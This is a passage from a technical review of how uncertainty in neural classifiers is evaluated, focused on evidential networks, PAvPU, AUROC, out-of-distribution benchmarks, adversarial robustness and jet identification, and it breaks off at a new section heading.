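The network flags 70% of its errors as uncertain, and the predictions it leaves unflagged are more reliable than average. But its uncertainty accuracy is lower than that of a network that never flags anything.

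### Why flagging nothing can score higher

Each flag on a wrong prediction adds one to the numerator of uncertainty accuracy, and each flag on a correct prediction removes one. With N predictions in total,

uncertainty accuracy = ordinary accuracy + (TU − FU) / N

Flagging therefore raises the score only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. In the example, 47% of them are wrong, so the score falls from 0.90 to 0.89. For a calibrated two-class network, the predicted class is right at least half the time at every level of confidence, so flagging the least confident predictions cannot raise the expected score.

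The measure also gives missed errors and unnecessary reviews equal weight. If a missed error has ten times the weight of an unnecessary review, the network in the example has a total penalty of 80 + 10 × 30 = 380, compared with 1,000 for flagging nothing.

This problem affects published results. The ratios that Mukhoti and Gal report imply that 8% to 10% of their patches were misclassified, so flagging no patches as uncertain would have given a PAvPU of at least 0.90. Their networks scored between 0.66 and 0.85. On the same dropout network, mutual information had a higher PAvPU than entropy (0.83 compared with 0.79), but it flagged only 67% of the misclassified patches, while entropy flagged 90%. Mutual information scored higher largely because it flagged fewer patches overall, about 20% instead of 29%.

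Asgharnezhad and colleagues published ratios instead of counts, but their results at a threshold of 0.3 fit the following counts for 131 test images almost exactly:

| Method | TC | FU | FC | TU | Uncertainty accuracy | If it flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 88 | 37 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 97 | 28 | 1 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 93 | 29 | 2 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

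They concluded that ensembles capture uncertainty more reliably. The plain ensemble and the dropout network each caught five of the six errors, but the ensemble raised nine fewer false alarms. With only six errors, catching one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Reviewing 33 of 131 X-rays to catch five of six errors could be worthwhile in a hospital, even though flagging nothing would give a much higher uncertainty accuracy.

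### The threshold and the error rate

Raising the threshold flags fewer predictions, so sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise. Uncertainty accuracy equals the error rate when every prediction is flagged and the ordinary accuracy when none is. A value at one threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator chose that threshold.

Researchers have set the uncertainty threshold in several ways. Mukhoti and Gal used the mean uncertainty on the validation set. Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, used the median, which always flags half of all predictions. If 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, even a perfect ranking then has an uncertainty accuracy of only 0.60, because 400 of the 500 flagged predictions are correct. Asgharnezhad and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and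 chose 0.3 as a good compromise, apparently using the same test images on which they reported the results. A threshold chosen this way can look better than it would on new cases, especially when there are so few errors.

The value of an entropy threshold can also be misleading. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that a low threshold demands very high confidence, and say that for two classes, 0.1 bits corresponds to a top probability of about 0.93. The correct probability is about 0.987, since a top probability of 0.93 gives an entropy of 0.37 bits.

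The error rate matters even when the score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones equally well. In the table, sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the earlier example, and only the number of errors changes.

| Wrong predictions in 1,000 | Uncertainty accuracy | If it flagged nothing | Uncertainty precision | Right when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.993 |
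| 100 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.965 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.876 |

Uncertainty accuracy is highest in the first row, even though flagging predictions as uncertain lowers it the most there. Precision rises down the table because errors become more common, although the network gets no better at finding them. Neither measure allows a fair comparison between networks with different error rates.

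### Correct predictions that should be uncertain

The matrix treats every correct but uncertain prediction as a fault. Mukhoti and Gal assume only that a confident model should be accurate, while an unconfident one may or may not be. They give the example of a class that is rare in the training data, which a network may label correctly even though its uncertainty is justified. PAvPU still lowers the network's score in that case.

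Noise in the outcomes creates the same difficulty. Suppose that each of 1,000 inputs belongs to one class with probability 0.6, and that a network outputs exactly this probability every time. It always predicts the more likely class and is right about 600 times. Since its output never changes, it must flag either all the predictions as uncertain or none of them, which gives an uncertainty accuracy of about 0.4 or 0.6, respectively. A higher score would require information that predicts the individual outcomes.

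Ideally, according to Gharoun and colleagues, all correct predictions would be certain and all wrong ones uncertain. They warn that a low expected calibration error can hide confident mistakes, because each bin averages them with correct predictions. They are right, but a calibrated network must make some confident mistakes. Of 1,000 predictions made with 0.95 confidence, about 50 should be wrong. A better uncertainty score could flag these 50 only if their inputs differed in some way from the other 950. Gharoun and colleagues look for such differences by comparing each input with similar cases, then flatten the probabilities of predictions that seem likely to be wrong.

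A score that correctly measures epistemic uncertainty can still do badly on the uncertainty confusion matrix. Suppose an evidential network outputs (500, 500) for 1,000 inputs, correctly indicating even odds. The vacuity is 0.002, which is correct because epistemic uncertainty is low, but a vacuity threshold then marks all 1,000 predictions as certain, and about 500 count as false certainty. The entropy of the mean prediction is one bit, so an entropy threshold flags all 1,000 and catches every error, but only because entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty.

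### Comparison with chance

One correction is to subtract the uncertainty accuracy expected from flagging the same number of predictions at random. In the 1,000-prediction example, flagging 150 predictions at random gives an expected uncertainty accuracy of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so the network's 0.89 is 0.11 above chance. Flagging nothing scores 0.90, which is zero above chance because its chance level is also 0.90.

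Ma and colleagues develop this idea into a measure they call PAvPU Surplus:

surplus = 2 × [P(right | certain) − P(right)] × P(certain) / √(P(right) × P(wrong))

The bracket is the gain in accuracy from accepting only certain predictions. Multiplying by the share of certain predictions prevents a network from scoring well by accepting only a few. In the example, the surplus is 2 × 0.065 × 0.85 / 0.3, or about 0.37. The surplus is zero if no predictions are flagged or if they are flagged at random, and negative if the flagged predictions are more accurate than the rest.

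Ma and colleagues tested eight segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The correction had its clearest effect on patches that straddle the edge between two objects. For the two networks they examined in detail, PAvPU on these patches was about 0.85, while the surplus was slightly below zero. Uncertainty therefore did not help separate right from wrong patches there, even though PAvPU was higher than on any other kind of patch. When uncertainty and correctness are unrelated, PAvPU can be that high only if nearly all patches get the same mark, certain or uncertain, and most patches are right or most are wrong.

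They also recommend reporting results for each category. Uncertainty tends to be much higher for rare categories, such as pedestrians, than for roads and buildings. A single threshold may therefore flag most patches of a rare category as uncertain, and the network's PAvPU is then higher if it gets those patches wrong.

The surplus still depends partly on accuracy, although Ma and colleagues intend it to remove that dependence. A network that flagged all of its wrong predictions and no others would have a surplus of 0.60 at 90% accuracy but 0.28 at 98%. In their comparison, the least accurate of the eight networks had the highest surplus and the highest PAvPU. They suggest that small models are better at uncertainty and large ones at accuracy, but the result may be partly due to the higher maximum surplus that less accurate networks can reach.

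### A training loss built from the matrix

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, turned uncertainty accuracy into a training objective. The counts themselves have no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually moves no prediction from one cell to another. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore replace each count with a sum of smooth terms. With p as the probability of the predicted class and u as the entropy of the prediction, each prediction adds one term to its cell:

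correct and certain: p × (1 − tanh u)

correct and uncertain: p × tanh u

wrong and certain: (1 − p) × (1 − tanh u)

wrong and uncertain: (1 − p) × tanh u

The function tanh converts entropy to a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is then

loss = log(1 + (FU + FC) / (TC + TU))

With ordinary counts, this is the negative logarithm of uncertainty accuracy, which is 0.117 in the 1,000-prediction example. Krishnan and Tickoo add it, with an adjustable weight, to the network's usual loss. They train with the usual loss alone for the first few epochs, then set the threshold halfway between the mean uncertainties of correct and wrong predictions. A version that averages over many thresholds gave similar results but took more computation.

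The loss has the same weakness as the measure. Flagging nothing in the example would reduce the loss from 0.117 to 0.105. The smooth terms add another problem, because the factor 1 − p is small for confident errors, which matter most. With two classes, a wrong and certain prediction contributes about 0.07 to its cell at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Taken alone, the term rewards greater confidence in the error, and only the usual classification loss counteracts this.

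The method nevertheless improved calibration in practice. Krishnan and Tickoo tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using clean images and 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the added loss reduced the expected calibration error from 4.6% to 3.4% on clean images and from 31.5% to 23.2% at the strongest level of corruption. A Bayesian network trained with the loss had lower calibration errors under strong corruption than every other method they tested, including deep ensembles. Krishnan and Tickoo did not test evidential networks.

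Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, use a related loss that penalizes both confident errors and uncertain correct predictions. They add a Bayesian output stage to SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in images. The loss helps train two other networks that alter the colours and shapes in training images to find changes for which uncertainty and error no longer match. They then train the segmentation model on the altered images, without applying this loss to it directly. They report better segmentation and a stronger link between uncertainty and error across 23 kinds of images absent from training.

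### Measures without a threshold

An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by sorting the predictions from most to least certain and considering every cut-off. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share rejected. A risk-coverage curve presents the same information by plotting the error rate among the remaining predictions (risk) against the share kept (coverage). The network in the 1,000-prediction example has a coverage of 85% and a risk of 30/850, or 3.5%. The threshold plots in the original evidential paper by Sensoy and colleagues omit coverage.

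The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. When used to evaluate error detection, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It summarizes uncertainty sensitivity and specificity over all thresholds.

Suppose a network makes ten predictions and, ranked from most to least certain, only the seventh and tenth are wrong. The risk is zero for the first six, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10 as the remaining predictions are added. The AURC is the mean of these ten risks, 0.058. For the AUROC, the wrong prediction is more uncertain in 14 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, which gives 0.875.

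AURC depends on both ordinary accuracy and the ranking. With two errors in ten, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.031, while a random ranking has an expected AURC of 0.2. Including accuracy makes sense when choosing a complete system, because the errors that remain are what matter. To judge only the uncertainty score, an evaluator can subtract the best achievable value, which leaves 0.027 in this example.

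AUROC does not change with the error rate if the mix of errors and the mix of correct predictions stay the same. It does depend on which errors a network makes, so a network that makes many additional obvious mistakes, all with high uncertainty, will have a higher AUROC but be less useful. The area under the curve of uncertainty precision against sensitivity (AUPR) depends much more on the error rate. Random scores have an AUPR equal to the error rate, so making more mistakes raises the baseline.

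### Error detection by evidential networks

Shen and colleagues compared nine evidential methods on selective classification, the task of rejecting the predictions most likely to be wrong. Six are direct methods, including Fisher-EDL, which appeared as I-EDL in Yoon and Kim's comparison of Brier scores. The other three use distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from many networks or many dropout runs. All methods used the same base architecture for each dataset, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows the results with the top class probability as the certainty score.

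| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network (2019) | 85.4 | 0.866 | 57.9 | 0.818 | 0.740 |
| Belief matching | 88.7 | 0.900 | 54.3 | 0.826 | 0.769 |
| Posterior network | 88.4 | 0.892 | 58.0 | 0.826 | 0.754 |
| Natural posterior network | 83.2 | 0.864 | 56.0 | 0.822 | 0.762 |
| Original evidential network | 89.9 | 0.897 | 62.9 | 0.849 | 0.749 |
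| Fisher-EDL | 88.2 | 0.904 | 55.9 | 0.861 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble distillation | 89.4 | 0.896 | 65.0 | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| Dropout distillation | 89.1 | 0.893 | 61.0 | 0.844 | 0.742 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 89.4 | 0.902 | 65.4 | 0.857 | 0.732 |

All nine methods are far better than chance at detecting their own errors. On CIFAR-10, seven of them have AUROCs within about 0.01 of each other. Fisher-EDL has the highest AUROC on both datasets, so these results do not show the clear advantage that Shen and colleagues conclude distillation has. Distillation's advantage on CIFAR-100 is mainly in accuracy. Bootstrap distillation misclassifies 35% of the test images and Fisher-EDL 44%, with almost the same AUROC. If both networks rejected the same share of predictions, the distilled one would probably have fewer errors left.

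AUPR would lead to a different and less sensible choice. On CIFAR-100, the two methods with the highest accuracy have the lowest AUPR. On CIFAR-10, the natural posterior network has the lowest accuracy of the nine methods and the highest AUPR (0.544), while the original evidential network has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUPR.

The choice of score matters about as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-100, the top probability detected errors better than the entropy of the mean prediction for every method, by 0.003 to 0.025. With entropy, bootstrap distillation falls to 0.832, below the original evidential network's 0.845.

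Both scores depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. Shen and colleagues chose them because errors can come from either kind of uncertainty. That choice is reasonable for this task, but the results contain no evidence that the distribution's spread helps detect errors. The comparison also has no ordinary softmax network, so it cannot show whether evidential training improved error detection.

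Tests of the spread itself have been less favourable. On the citation network Cora, Zhao and colleagues found that vacuity detected errors less well than entropy, and in Wang's experiment with *Moby-Dick*, rejecting predictions by vacuity was no better than rejecting them at random. An evaluator could check any other evidential network by building two matrices from the same predictions, flagging the 150 with the highest vacuity in one and the 150 with the lowest top probability in the other. Both matrices would have the same number of flags and the same number of errors, so a difference in any of the five measures would come only from how vacuity and top probability rank the predictions.

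## Tests on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

If an input belongs to none of the known classes, any class the network predicts is wrong, so a useful uncertainty score should be high. Good results on such inputs are a large part of the case for evidential networks. In the standard test, researchers train a network on one dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from another source as the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They score each image's uncertainty and use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

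The difficulty of the test depends on the OOD inputs chosen. Far outliers, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles, differ from the training data in both subject and appearance. Near outliers belong to new classes that resemble the known ones, such as foxes for a network trained on cats and dogs. Researchers also use blurred or otherwise corrupted versions of familiar images. These still have a correct label, so high uncertainty is appropriate only if the corruption has removed information needed to classify the image.

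Overlap between the training and outlier datasets can distort the results. Tiny ImageNet, a common source of outliers for CIFAR-10, includes several breeds of dog and cat, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each animal. A network that confidently labels a retriever as a dog is right, but the test counts its confidence as a failure.

A detector with a high AUROC may still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that catches 90% of the OOD inputs then also flags about 30% of the familiar ones. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the user gets 90 correct alarms and almost 3,000 false ones.

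### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues tested evidential classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against four sets of 10,000 OOD images. Three sets came from other collections (house numbers, clothing and Tiny ImageNet), and the fourth contained the familiar test images after blurring, pixel shuffling and contrast changes. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, averaged over five runs, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second. The last row is for a network trained to reproduce the predictions of 100 ordinary networks.

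| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network (2019) | 0.726 / 0.748 | 0.798 / 0.731 | 0.740 / 0.616 | 0.776 / 0.729 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 / 0.715 | 0.936 / 0.746 | 0.874 / 0.714 | 0.988 / 0.648 |
| Posterior network | 0.944 / 0.759 | 0.898 / 0.708 | 0.863 / 0.644 | 0.968 / 0.579 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.178 / 0.564 | 0.210 / 0.416 | 0.263 / 0.435 | 0.149 / 0.532 |
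| Original evidential network | 0.962 / 0.687 | 0.903 / 0.748 | 0.863 / 0.737 | 0.987 / 0.505 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.913 / 0.713 | 0.869 / 0.710 | 0.861 / 0.748 | 0.951 / 0.548 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 / 0.781 | 0.927 / 0.796 | 0.890 / 0.766 | 0.957 / 0.684 |

Belief matching, the posterior network, the original evidential network and Fisher-EDL all did well when trained on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet was the hardest set for each of them, probably because its photographs look most like those in CIFAR-10. When trained on CIFAR-100, only distillation exceeded 0.76 on any set. The original evidential network detected corrupted images almost perfectly when trained on CIFAR-10 but no better than chance when trained on CIFAR-100. Results on CIFAR-100 varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.12, so small differences between methods there mean little. Shen and colleagues did not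 include an ordinary softmax network in these tests or in their error-detection tests.

With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, the natural posterior network scored far below chance on CIFAR-10, because mutual information was usually lower on OOD images than on familiar ones. Differential entropy gave better scores, between 0.55 and 0.70. The two measures probably differed because the network assigned more total evidence to OOD images but spread it more evenly among the classes. Mutual information depends mostly on the total, while differential entropy also reflects how evenly the evidence is divided.

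### Dirichlet strength as an energy score

Shen and colleagues also varied the regularization weight lambda from 0.0001 to 0.1 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Smaller values gave a higher average AUROC over the four OOD sets. This is consistent with the training loss, which has a fixed target for the Dirichlet strength of familiar inputs, S = K + 1/lambda, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the target is 20 when lambda is 0.1 and 10,010 when lambda is 0.0001. A flat distribution, which represents no evidence, has a strength of 10, so the target is much further from it at the smaller lambda.

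The setting that worked best for detecting unfamiliar images also makes the network report almost no uncertainty about the class probabilities of familiar ones, however few images it was trained on. At lambda = 0.0001, the target standard deviation for a class with a true probability of 0.7 is only about 0.005.

Shen and colleagues explain the good detection results by comparing evidential networks with energy-based detectors, which use the raw scores of an ordinary classifier:

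energy = −log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

In an evidential network with alpha_k = exp(z_k), the Dirichlet strength S is the sum of exp(z_k) over the classes, so the energy is −log S. Vacuity is K/S, so sorting inputs by vacuity or by energy gives the same order.

Energy-based training and prior networks also have similar objectives. Energy-based training adds penalties to the cross-entropy for familiar inputs with energy above a chosen limit and for outliers with energy below another. With ten classes and 100 units of target evidence, a prior network's targets correspond to energies of about −4.7 for familiar inputs and −2.3 for outliers. Methods trained without outlier data have only the target for familiar inputs, so the energy of unfamiliar inputs depends on how the network generalizes.

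If this interpretation is right, the Dirichlet theory behind the loss should matter less than the targets. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. The new loss does not use a KL divergence or an average over a Dirichlet distribution, but the networks detected OOD images about as well as they did with the original loss.

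An uncertainty score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network was trained on 500 images and another on 50,000, and both output S = 110 for familiar images and S = 30 for house numbers. Both have a perfect AUROC, but they assign the same uncertainty to familiar images even though one was trained on a hundred times as many. Detection only requires the score to differ between the two sources, and a difference in background or texture can be enough.

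### Outliers, densities and collapsed features

Outlier data and density models, the two additions meant to improve detection, helped on a simple problem with three clusters of points in a plane. Belief matching, which has neither, could not separate the clusters from the empty space around them, while the prior network and both kinds of posterior network did much better.

Neither addition gave a clear advantage on images. For CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues trained the prior network with Tiny ImageNet as its outliers, but its AUROC on that same dataset was only 0.616, lower than every other method except the natural posterior network. They traced part of the problem to batch normalization, a common layer that rescales features using statistics from a batch of examples. Removing these layers improved detection, which may explain why earlier studies reported such different results for prior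 networks.

The problem with the density models lay in the features. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with two feature dimensions so they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the encoder mapped OOD images into the same regions as familiar ones. A better density model cannot undo this overlap, which is called feature collapse.

### Attacks on the prediction and the uncertainty

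Unlike tests with outliers, adversarial tests use inputs altered to deceive the network. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four Dirichlet models: the original evidential network, the 2019 prior network, the posterior network and a network distilled from an ensemble. They mainly used projected gradient descent, which changes an input in many small steps while keeping it within a fixed distance, or radius, of the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.009.

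The first attacks aimed to change the predicted class. Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether differential entropy could separate attacked images from unchanged ones, using AUPR, which is 0.50 for random scores when the groups are equally large. At a radius of 0.5, the four models scored between 0.42 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 4, the posterior network scored 0.312. A completely reversed ranking would score 0.307, so the network was more certain about nearly all the attacked images than about the unchanged ones. In one example, small changes to an image of a frog produced confident predictions of a deer and a bird.

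The formula for the predicted probability helps explain this. The attack maximizes the cross-entropy, −log(alpha_c/S), where c is the true class. In a model that adds 1 to the evidence, alpha_c cannot fall below 1. Once the evidence for the true class is gone, the attack can increase the loss further only by increasing S, which means adding evidence for wrong classes and lowering the vacuity.

The posterior and distilled networks were better at detecting the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack that takes a single step. Sensoy and colleagues used this method in the original evidential paper, so their favourable results do not show that the uncertainty would reveal a stronger attack.

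Kopetzki and colleagues also report that, under attack, certainty no longer indicated correct predictions. For the original evidential network on CIFAR-10, the AUPR fell from 0.979 without an attack to 0.102 at an attack radius of 0.5. These values make sense only if correct predictions are the positive class, in which case random scores have an AUPR equal to the accuracy. Much of the fall may therefore reflect lower accuracy rather than a worse ranking by uncertainty.

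The second kind of attack targeted the uncertainty directly, either raising the differential entropy for familiar images to make them look unfamiliar or lowering it for OOD images to make them look familiar. The table gives the AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.1 | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.5 | OOD images attacked, radius 0.1 | OOD images attacked, radius 0.5 |
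|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 0.818 | 0.643 | 0.224 | 0.605 | 0.233 |
| Prior network (2019) | 0.544 | 0.401 | 0.179 | 0.407 | 0.195 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.289 | 0.720 | 0.208 |
| Original evidential network | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.217 | 0.582 | 0.346 |

Several models' AUPR fell to a minimum of 0.154 at larger radii, which is the value for a completely reversed ranking if the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are the positive class and the 26,032 house-number images are the negative class. Random scores would then have an AUPR of 0.28, so most of the models were already below chance at a radius of 0.5.

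The posterior network looked more robust on electric motor sensor readings, which have no fixed upper or lower limit. When Kopetzki and colleagues attacked OOD readings, its AUPR fell from 0.745 to 0.321 at a radius of 0.5, then rose to 0.994 at a radius of 4. A larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does, so an ideal attack could not become less effective as the radius grew. The rise therefore shows that the attack method failed at large radii and is not evidence that the network was safe there.

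### Partial protection from noise and adversarial training

Kopetzki and colleagues tried three defences, each adding a different kind of altered image to the training data: images with random noise, images attacked to change the label, and images attacked to change the uncertainty. They evaluated the defences with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input as familiar or unfamiliar and takes the majority result. A large enough majority mathematically guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius can reverse that result.

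The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 and house-number images for which the original evidential network's verdict was both correct and guaranteed. Sigma is the standard deviation of the noise used for smoothing.

| Training | CIFAR-10, sigma 0.1 | House numbers, sigma 0.1 | CIFAR-10, sigma 0.5 | House numbers, sigma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |
| With random noise | 58.9 | 92.9 | 63.9 | 85.6 |
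| With label attacks | 29.4 | 96.6 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| With uncertainty attacks | 38.6 | 77.9 | 1.0 | 99.8 |

A detector that called every image unfamiliar would score 0 and 100, an average of 50%, so the two columns for each sigma have to be read together. Ordinary training averaged about 54% at either noise level, barely better than such a detector. Training with noise raised the average to about 75%. The two kinds of adversarial training gave smaller gains at sigma = 0.1. At 0.5 they made the network classify almost everything as unfamiliar, and the average fell slightly, to 51% with label attacks and 50% with uncertainty attacks.

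Kopetzki and colleagues emphasize that no defence worked equally well on familiar and OOD images. They also found that the guarantee can apply to a wrong verdict. At sigma = 0.1, this happened for 43% of images after ordinary training, 40% after training with noise and 68% after training with label attacks.

Pandey, Choi and Yu later tested a larger KL penalty, which also partly defends against attacks on the label but lowers accuracy.

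### Benchmarks from 2026

In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues compared evidential networks with an ordinary network and many alternatives. The near outliers for ImageNet came from two collections, one with classes easily confused with ImageNet's and one of 5,879 images, each inspected to rule out any ImageNet object. The far outliers were photographs of textures and of plants and animals. The table gives the mean AUROC over three runs.

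| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Original evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
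| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural posterior network | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

The original evidential network did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns. On CIFAR-10 the differences were within the variation between runs, but on ImageNet they were much larger than that variation. The posterior network was only slightly better than chance on ImageNet. The natural posterior network scored far below chance on CIFAR-10, as it did in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, so an error in a single implementation is a less likely explanation.

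The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but measures uncertainty from the lowest and highest probability they give each class. It outperforms the evidential network but takes longer to train. On ImageNet, training took about 25 hours for ensemble methods and three hours for single models.

Hofman and colleagues generally used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, so a different penalty might improve the evidential results. On CIFAR-10 they used a final KL weight of 1.0, ten times the largest value Shen and colleagues tested, although the two penalties are not identical. On ImageNet the weight was 0.01, so a heavy penalty is a less plausible explanation for poor results there.

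In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested an evidential network trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers, images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The energy and nearest-neighbour scores in the table use the ordinary network's outputs and features, so they required no extra training. GOEN is Ray's own method.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Mean AUROC |
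|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, top probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Ordinary network, energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Ordinary network, nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

An ordinary network's energy score was about as good as vacuity on house numbers and better on the other two sets. This supports the energy interpretation, since the ordinary network had no Dirichlet distribution. The evidential network also had the lowest accuracy (82%) and a calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary network.

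The baselines used only one random seed, and some were probably undertrained. The ordinary network was 87% accurate and the ensemble of five such networks was 95% accurate, which suggests undertraining because averaging usually produces a much smaller gap. The comparison also favours GOEN, because Ray trained its final stage on noise and on house-number images separate from the test images. But a version of GOEN trained with noise but no house-number images still reached 0.922 on house numbers, so exposure to that dataset does not explain most of its advantage.

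GOEN combines features from two depths of the network and measures their distance from each known class. Ray found that adding a loss to pull each class's features into a tight cluster reduced the mean AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937 but slightly raised accuracy. This is consistent with feature collapse, since features suited to classification may retain too little information to recognize a new class. The evidence is weak because the drop of 0.011 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between seeds, 0.0085.

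### Finding unknown jets at the Large Hadron Collider

Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors, but they can also be what researchers are looking for. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists use neural networks to infer which particle started each jet, and a jet unlike any known kind could be a sign of new physics.

In *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*, Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 880,000 simulated jets from gluons, light quarks, top quarks, W bosons and Z bosons. To imitate anomalies, they left some of these classes out of training. They then tested whether vacuity was higher for the omitted classes. They used the original evidential loss and multiplied the usual KL weight by a factor between 0 and 1. They compared this method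 with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten dropout runs.

| Method | Top quarks held out | W and Z bosons held out | All three held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, KL factor 0 | 0.380 | 0.824 | 0.386 |
| Evidential, KL factor 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Evidential, KL factor 0.5 | 0.754 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Evidential, KL factor 1 | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Ensemble | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
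| Dropout | 0.656 | 0.717 | 0.693 |

With a nonzero penalty, vacuity had an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.75, so it was somewhat informative about the unknown jets but far from a reliable detector. The ensemble did slightly better in each case, although the last two columns list the same AUROC and the same accuracy for it, which may be a copying error. The evidential network needed a tenth of the ensemble's parameters and computation.

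Without the penalty, the evidential network had the best result of all on W and Z bosons but was worse than chance on top quarks. Khot and colleagues discount the good result because the uncertainties were all close to zero and noisy, but a small range does not by itself affect AUROC. The more serious problem is that the best penalty depended on which particle was missing, so physicists searching for an unknown particle could not know which setting to choose.

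The main source of false alarms was jets from quarks and gluons, which have similar patterns and are hard to tell apart. Many had vacuity in the same high range as the held-out jets, even when the network classified them correctly. A threshold on vacuity would therefore select large numbers of them along with the anomalies. Quark and gluon jets are by far the most common jets in real collisions, so the problem would be worse outside this balanced test.

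The evidential networks were better than the ensemble at detecting their own mistakes. With all five classes in training and a KL factor of 0.1, vacuity separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.772 for the ensemble. On a larger collection with ten classes, the AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.782. The ensemble's uncertainty score was the largest standard deviation among its class probabilities. This measures disagreement and may miss errors that all ten networks make, so the results don't show that vacuity would outperform the ensemble's average top probability.

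Results on a second dataset show more directly that vacuity was responding to class overlap. Khot and colleagues trained on 1.2 million jets from a set of two million simulated ones, half from top quarks and half from lighter quarks and gluons. Misclassified jets with a vacuity above 0.8 lay where the features of the two classes overlapped. With so many training examples, a lack of data is unlikely to explain such high uncertainty, and most of it would count as noise under a score that separated the two kinds of uncertainty. They also found that the average uncertainty on this dataset stayed constant as they enlarged the training set, as the fixed-target analysis by Shen and colleagues predicts.

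## Proposed repairs through distillation, new objectives and recalibration

Researchers have tried to repair evidential networks through distillation, which changes what the network learns to imitate, through new losses or types of output, and through recalibration, which adjusts the outputs of a trained network. Any of these can improve test scores without changing what the uncertainty measures. That changes only if the predicted spread comes to depend on how firmly the data determine a prediction. Under the usual losses it does not, because their target is the same for a training set of any size.

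### Distilling many networks into one

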